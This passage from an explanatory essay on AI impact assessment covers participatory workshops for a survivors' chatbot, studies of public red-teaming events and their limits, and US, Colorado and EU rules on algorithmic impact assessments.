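The claim is stronger for risks that depend on a person's circumstances. No measurement of Zuzi's answers would show that an abuser reads the user's phone, and "talk to someone you trust" would pass most tests of safe advice. But survivors may not have been the only people who could identify these risks. Eight of the participants were social workers and service providers, who might have raised the same points in an ordinary expert review, and the report does not say which participants raised them.

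The students predicted dependency but did not demonstrate it, since two workshops are too short for a habit to form. To find out whether Zenith makes people dependent, researchers would have to follow users for months and compare them with similar people who do not use it. Like the toolkit's sessions, the workshops are probably best seen as a way to decide what an audit should look for.

The summary also says that findings carry more weight when news coverage or legal requirements put pressure on the developer, and that without it an assessment can become symbolic. The three cases fit this, since San José was the only one to appear on a newspaper's front page and the only one to narrow its system's purpose. But a city also answers to voters, unlike a nonprofit or a private company, so the cases differ too much to show how much the press mattered.

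### The study of red-teaming

Data & Society examined red-teaming more broadly in a separate project. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, presents the results and was published in February 2025. The institute produced the report with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), a nonprofit that helps communities recognise and manage flaws in AI. It is not an AIMLab publication, but two of its seven authors, Ranjit Singh and Jacob Metcalf, were on the lab's original team, Young and Kneese gave feedback, and the Siegel Family Endowment helped fund both projects. Data & Society's page about the lab lists another piece on red-teaming, *Scaling Up Mischief*, but not this report.

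The researchers interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public events. At the DEF CON security conference in August 2023, visitors competed to find flaws in models from eight developers. In January 2024, election officials and other experts checked how five models answered questions about voting. The following month, residents of Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, looked for failures and also tried out practical uses such as planning a business. ARVA, one of the two organisations behind the study, had helped to host the DEF CON event and so had a stake in what it was studying. The researchers found most interviewees through their own contacts, so the interviews show the range of opinion but not how common each view is.

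Red-teaming is older than AI. Singh and colleagues trace it to the Catholic Church's devil's advocates, to war games and to the teams that tested the reliability of aerospace vehicles. Its forms include arguing against an organisation's prevailing view, acting out a crisis, and probing a system for weaknesses. The idea of using outsiders came from computer security. In the 1980s governments and the press portrayed hackers as criminals, but in 1998 the US Senate invited members of one hacker group to testify about security, and by the early 2010s Google and Facebook were paying outsiders who reported flaws. Social media companies came to rely on users to flag harmful posts. With generative AI, developers' own models could produce harmful material, and companies combined these older practices to test them.

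In AI, red-teaming now usually means typing in requests to see whether a model responds badly. Several security specialists objected that this is closer to ordinary quality control. In their field, a red team also examines an organisation's staff, routines and assumptions, and looks for what everyone else has overlooked. Another weakness of the narrower practice is that people trying to make a model fail do not behave like ordinary users. "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users," said one practitioner, whom the report calls Paras.

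Most interviewees thought red-teaming worked best shortly before release, once developers know what a product is for. An auditing expert partly disagreed, because testing at that stage cannot show how people will use the product or how often a given harm will occur. He wanted a second evaluation after release, based on conversations with real users.

The choice of testers also affects what red-teaming finds. The report distinguishes three kinds of expertise: knowledge of AI, knowledge of a field such as medicine, and knowledge of a culture or community. A community college student at DEF CON used her knowledge of a community when she asked a model about her small home town in India and received only generalities. Instructions matter as well. The DEF CON organisers gave testers a list of 21 kinds of failure, which helped to cover known problems, but Paras warned that people given such a list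 tend to find only what is on it.

Finding a problem often led to no further action. Companies rarely told outside testers what they had done with their results, and confidentiality agreements discouraged some testers from raising a safety issue with a company in case they later wanted to write about it. One industry practitioner explained that the customers who use a model often have the power to reduce a harm, but the people who know how to reduce it work on the model itself. Paras compared red-teaming to a rapid COVID test, because a positive result probably means there is a problem but a negative one does not rule it out.

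Singh and colleagues recommend examining the organisation that builds a model and the society that uses it, as well as the model's answers. They want AI evaluators to learn from safety engineers, who study how unsafe routines become normal. They also call for companies to act on the findings of public events, and for the public to be involved before a system is finished. Most public events only let people evaluate a product that already exists. The report compares this to flagging posts on social media, because both turn people's concerns into labelled data. The Zenith workshops had the same weakness.

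The report's most original proposal is a "reasonable expectation of safety", adapted from privacy law. This standard would depend on whether a person used a system as its rules intended and whether the public considers that person's expectation of safety reasonable. One illustration is the case of Jake Moffatt, a Canadian traveller who relied on wrong information about bereavement fares from Air Canada's chatbot. A tribunal held the airline liable in 2024 and saw no reason why he should have checked the chatbot's answer against another page of the same website. The proposal would be harder to apply to Zenith, where a user might follow every rule and still slowly become dependent.

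### Red-teaming as a show of safety

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues are more sceptical. For *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), they examined six exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and found no agreement on what to test, who should test it or what to publish. Only half led to the release of specific examples of harmful behaviour. Testers with little time tended to repeat whatever easily produced a bad answer, so more complicated risks could go untested. The researchers accept that red-teaming can be useful, but argue that presenting it as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater", a display that reassures regulators without making anyone much safer. They propose a list of questions for organisers, including who must fix the problems and how to tell whether the fix worked.

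Singh and colleagues cite this criticism, and their interviews support it. The two groups differ mainly in what they hope public events will achieve. Singh's team values these events even when they uncover few new flaws, because participants learn what AI can and cannot do. But a company can advertise such an event as proof that it listens, and Zuri, a student who took part at DEF CON, suspected that the companies were "just harvesting data". Educating the public is beneficial, but it is a poor substitute for making the products safer.

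The narrowness that both groups criticise persisted in 2026. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who create or use collections of test questions for language models. They found that the way practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook who the user is, what the setting is and what kind of interaction it is. The Zuzi workshops were designed to supply this information.

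### Participation and scale

Twenty-seven people could examine Zuzi in some detail because it has one main purpose and a fairly well-defined group of users. GPT-4, which Zuzi runs on, could be used for many purposes in many countries, and no series of workshops could represent everyone it might affect. Critics of participation therefore doubt that it can work for general-purpose models. Organisers already struggle with smaller systems. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) found that most projects ask people about particular details but do not let them make the important decisions. Many projects are short of time and money, so they use stand-ins for the affected people, sometimes including software.

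Meg Young answers this objection in *Participatory AI*. She concedes that companies and governments like to make decisions centrally and use one system everywhere, whereas communities have local needs. But she argues that the conflict is "not irresoluble", because communities can direct developers towards problems worth solving. Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024) develop the argument in *Participation versus scale*, pointing out that commercial AI spread because companies invested heavily in making it work in many places. Participation would need comparable investment in lasting organisations, staff and methods, so its small scale today partly reflects what people have chosen to fund.

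This is a good reply to the complaint that workshops are few and small, but money alone would not settle what a developer should do when communities want different things from the same model. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, a 2024 conference paper by Harini Suresh, Emily Tseng, Young and colleagues, concedes that affected communities cannot meaningfully shape a model meant to serve every purpose. It proposes that they focus on the applications others build with the model and help to decide how each one uses it. The paper also proposes a "subfloor" between the model and its applications, where organisations in one field, such as health care or journalism, develop shared tools, standards and rules.

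For Zuzi, a subfloor might be a collection of scenarios that survivors' organisations across southern Africa wrote together and used to test any chatbot offering similar help. Each new project could start from what the 27 participants had learned about shared phones and dangerous advice, and include rural and younger survivors, whom those participants could not speak for. The organisations would have little influence over GPT-4 itself. If OpenAI changed or withdrew the model, they could test the replacement or stop using it, but they would have no part in the decision.

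## Impact assessment in US and EU law

AIMLab opened when several governments seemed likely to make impact assessments compulsory. Its field notes, *Measuring Justice*, which Data & Society (2024) published on 10 January 2024, named three measures that might do so: the US Congress's Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, California's AB 331, and the European Union's AI Act. As of December 2026, neither American bill has become law. The EU passed the AI Act in 2024 but has postponed its rules on impact assessment until December 2027.

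In its field notes, the lab expected difficulties even where a law passed. Companies and policymakers wanted a simple rubric that would work for many systems, but the lab doubted that such a rubric could capture how a system changes people's lives. It also worried about assessments that merely justify a decision. In 1970, for example, before construction of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline began, researchers prepared an environmental impact statement under a new federal law. Inuit leaders feared that the project, and the workers it brought, would alter entire ways of life. The statement considered ecological effects but did not fully examine these social effects, and supporters used it to argue for building the pipeline.

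### Bills in Congress and California

Members of Congress first introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy group that supports it. Senator Ron Wyden introduced the latest version, the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), in June 2025. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to require impact assessments of systems that make or assist important decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and health care. State attorneys general could sue over violations, and states could keep their own laws (BillTrack50, 2025). The bill went to a Senate committee on the day Wyden introduced it, and LegiScan (2025) lists no Senate action since. A related House bill is also in committee. Both bills will lapse if this Congress does not pass them before it ends in January 2027.

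AB 331 also failed. Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, later introduced AB 1018, which covered both developers and deployers of systems used for "consequential decisions", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). LAist reported that in September 2025 she held the bill over for a year to allow more talks with the governor and more than 70 opponents. One version combined impact assessments with notices to the people affected, rights to appeal and possible civil liability. Amendments in August 2026 narrowed the bill substantially, according to the Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026). The bill still died after missing the Senate's deadline, according to the *Bill Tracker* of the California Hospital Association, which opposed it.

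### Rules for federal agencies

The executive branch could act without Congress, at least on the government's own systems. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, asked the public how audits and impact assessments could make AI developers accountable. When Data & Society launched AIMLab, it cited this request as a sign that the public needed independent ways to check systems. In March 2024 the agency published a report with a nonbinding recommendation that government require independent evaluations of high-risk systems.

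The White House Office of Management and Budget went further that month with a memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI. Agencies had until December 2024 to assess systems that could affect people's rights or safety. For systems that could affect rights, they also had to consult affected communities and look for algorithmic discrimination.

The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 but kept the impact assessment. The new version combined the two categories into "high-impact AI" and gave agencies a year to comply. An agency must document a system's purpose, data and likely effects, have the assessment reviewed by someone who did not help develop the system, and stop using the system if it cannot meet the minimum requirements. Senior AI officials can grant waivers. The 2025 memorandum drops the separate duty to look for discrimination and leaves agencies more discretion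 over when to seek the public's views. Even so, its requirements are firmer than any Congress has passed for private companies.

### Colorado's repealed law

Colorado came closest to what the lab had expected. In 2024 it became the first state to regulate AI in important decisions about people's lives, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Its law would have required deployers to take reasonable care, manage risks, carry out impact assessments, review their systems every year and publish a summary, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

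None of these duties ever applied. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains that the state moved the starting date from February to 30 June 2026, while industry criticised the law and opponents challenged it in federal court. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. Duball's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* reports that the new act has no duty of care, compulsory risk management or impact assessments.

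The replacement focuses on individual decisions. From 1 January 2027, a deployer must tell people when it uses a covered system. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language, and the person can ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the attorney general enforces the act and, until 2030, must give an offender 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the act's start.

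A rejected job applicant may benefit more from these rights than from an assessment she would never have read. But she cannot tell from her own file whether the software makes more mistakes about women than about men. Detecting that means comparing many decisions, which the new act does not require deployers to do. The act also does not help people whom a system deters from applying.

### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

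Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services such as education or social housing, to assess a "high-risk" AI system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The Act applies this label to AI in areas including hiring, benefits and policing. Article 27 also covers any company that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, but it exempts systems that help run critical infrastructure. A private employer that provides no public services does not have to carry out the assessment, even though the Act classes its hiring software as high-risk.

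The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists six things an assessment must contain:

- how the deployer will use the system;
- for how long and how often;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect;
- what specific harms those people risk;
- how humans will oversee it;
- what the deployer will do if a risk materialises, including how people can complain.

The deployer may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on one by the developer, and must update the information when circumstances change.

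Affected people have no right to take part in the assessment. Recital 96, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding text, suggests that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations "where appropriate", but does not require them to. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page gives the full wording. Not requiring affected people's involvement is a serious omission, because officials may not know the harms they are supposed to list. A European welfare office could complete all six parts of its assessment and still miss the kind of fear that Virginia Eubanks found among families in Allegheny County.

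The deployer sends the results to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products. Public authorities must also register their use of a system in an EU database and supply a summary of the findings, according to the European Commission's *Annex 8* page. That part of the database is public, according to a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, but police and border agencies register in a closed section. Banks and insurers can choose whether to register, so the public may never see anything from their assessments.

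Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, a deployer can use a system even if the impact assessment finds a risk of harm. The deployer must notify the regulator but does not need permission, and it must have a plan for dealing with harm rather than proof that the harm is unlikely. Regulators have separate powers over dangerous systems. Member states must also set penalties for breaking the Act, which could include fines for a deployer that skips the assessment.

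### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), which moved the start date for the assessments from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly. If the system is meant for public authorities, its developer and deployer have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

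The Omnibus also changed how the assessment relates to the data protection impact assessment that European privacy law requires. Under the original Article 27, the new assessment would "complement" the old one. Deployers may now copy in parts of the data protection assessment, or refer to them, where those parts already meet an obligation. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, must provide a questionnaire that allows for this.

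A coalition of campaign groups led by European Digital Rights (EDRi) welcomed the decision to keep the assessment, which industry had wanted to remove or replace. But EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) warns that deployers may declare their privacy paperwork sufficient and never do the wider assessment. In practice, it says, most organisations concentrate on data security, but a system can also harm people through its design or through automation itself. This is plausible, since the American visa agency's privacy assessment had the same weakness.

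New York City's law, in force since July 2023, requires a bias audit of hiring software, which is narrower than an impact assessment.

| Rule | Who assesses | Whom they must consult | What the public sees | What follows from a bad finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal bill of 2025, not passed | The company | Affected groups and outside experts, where possible | Limited details in a public register | The company must try to reduce serious harm. |
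| White House memorandum of 2025 | The federal agency | Users and the public, where appropriate | A list of the agency's AI uses | The agency must reduce the risk or stop using the system. |
| Colorado's law of 2024, repealed | The deployer or its contractor | Nobody | A general summary | The deployer must report discrimination to the attorney general. |
| New York City's hiring law | An independent auditor | Nobody | A summary of the audit | The employer may go on using the software. |
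| Article 27 of the EU's AI Act | The deployer | Nobody | A summary from most public authorities | The deployer must plan a response and inform the regulator. |

### What Data & Society asked for

Data & Society wanted legislators to decide who would have a say in impact assessments before deciding what to measure. Its 2021 appeal to lawmakers, *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up*, called for assessment practices based on a broad consensus among industry, scholars and public interest advocates. The accompanying report, according to Data & Society's summary, warned against "defaulting to self-assessment and narrow technical metrics". The report also rejected a single model for every system, so it gave legislators principles but no text they could copy into a bill.

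A September 2023 policy brief, *Democratizing AI* (Gilman, 2023), was more specific. In it, Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, proposed eight principles for public participation. People should be involved from the decision to adopt an AI tool until after it is in use. Organisers should budget for the work, reach out to people who would not otherwise take part, provide technical advice and make clear which decisions the public can change. They should then measure whether participation made a difference, using criteria the public helped to choose.

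Gilman's last principle is that all this should be compulsory. Her ideal statute would define meaningful participation, require two-way discussion at specific stages, set aside money and provide for enforcement. Article 27 does none of this. Of the rules in the table, the White House memorandum comes closest, but it lets the agency decide when consultation is appropriate.

Her model is the environmental law that produced the pipeline statement, and she views it more favourably than the lab does. She cites a National Academies review which found that public participation was, on average, associated with better and more legitimate decisions. She also notes that agencies sometimes abandon projects that the public is likely to oppose. The association may arise partly because well-run agencies consult better. But although the pipeline shows how a mandate can fail, it is a single case from the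 law's first year, before decades of refinement, and doesn't show that mandates usually fail.

Gilman also describes a dispute at Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn, where in 2019 a landlord planned to replace tenants' keys with facial recognition. The tenants protested, hired lawyers and filed a formal complaint, and the landlord dropped the plan. Gilman argues that consulting the tenants first might have avoided the dispute, but the landlord could also have listened to them and installed the cameras anyway. A right to be consulted would have given the tenants an earlier hearing, but their power to stop the plan came from the protest and the lawyers.

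There is no evidence that AIMLab changed any of these laws. European legislators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, when the lab's first trial assessments had barely begun. Colorado later repealed the kind of requirement the lab had hoped to inform.

### The case for letting companies assess themselves

The best argument for self-assessment is that a company knows its own system. Its engineers have the data, understand the design and can change it before release, whereas outside assessors often start late and depend on the company for access. Regulators could not examine every system, and small organisations may be unable to pay an auditor. A company that finds a problem can also fix it immediately, without first arguing over whether to disclose it.

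In a passage quoted in MandE NEWS's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, Data & Society argues that the risk lies less in "a corrupted reporting and assessment process" than in industry's ability to define the methods and metrics. A company can report its results truthfully and still leave out any harm that its chosen measures do not capture. Voluntary consultation does not reliably fill this gap. *Going public* (2023), a study of commercial AI labs, found that the labs' consultation efforts were piecemeal, gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the labs.

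Hiring an outsider does not solve this problem if the industry still sets the rules. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with New York City's hiring law. The law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, software vendors and employers decided this themselves, in ways that failed to protect job applicants. Auditors also struggled to get the data they needed. Metcalf, who directed the programme behind AIMLab, had criticised self-assessment for years, so the study is not a neutral test of his position. Still, its evidence suggests that who defines the assessment matters at least as much as who performs it. A company could reasonably do much of the work itself if a public body chose the questions and could check the answers.

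### Cost and delay

Critics of compulsory assessment say that it costs too much and that nobody is ready for it. The EU gave both reasons for the Omnibus, saying that technical standards were late, member states had been slow to appoint regulators, and keeping the August 2026 date risked significantly higher costs.

These reasons justify postponing the developers' duties better than they justify postponing Article 27. A welfare office can list the people its software will affect without a technical standard, but it needs information from the developer and a regulator to receive the results. The Omnibus also delayed the developer's duty to provide that information. EDRi would have dealt with the shortage through earlier guidance and better-funded authorities. It also points out that the delay rewards developers for selling systems before the deadline, since those systems may escape the full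 rules.

The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed developers, sellers and users of AI for *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and found that many of those working in high-risk areas did not know how to assess risks to people's rights systematically. Metcalf had predicted this when the lab opened. The finding supports his case for testing methods before a law takes effect, but it can also support another postponement, and organisations have little reason to learn how to do an assessment they may never have to carry out.

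In AIMLab's guide, Data & Society answers the objection that impact assessments cost too much by arguing that an organisation without a large technical team can learn a good deal by talking to the people its system will affect. A small public body could then afford to list the affected groups and likely harms, as Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires. These conversations would not give a bank the error rates it needs to find out whether its credit software discriminates.

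### Assessment without enforcement

The best evidence on laws with few means of enforcement comes from New York City. The city requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited every year for race and sex bias, publish the results and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues including Metcalf, reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit results from 18 and notices from 13.

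The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs was exempt, since the law gives employers considerable discretion over whether it applies. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, which is what the title refers to. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the level below which discrimination is commonly suspected. Employers with worse results might have concluded that the law did not cover them, so the published audits may make hiring software in general look fairer than it is.

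The EU could face the same difficulty. Under the AI Act, a developer working in a high-risk area can decide that its system does not pose a significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. A public body using that system then has no duty under Article 27. The Commission wanted to stop requiring developers to enter these systems in the EU database. Legislators kept the requirement, but the entry no longer has to include the developer's reasons or the countries where it sells the system. Regulators can still demand the reasons, but a person refused a benefit, or a group campaigning for them, can no longer look them up.
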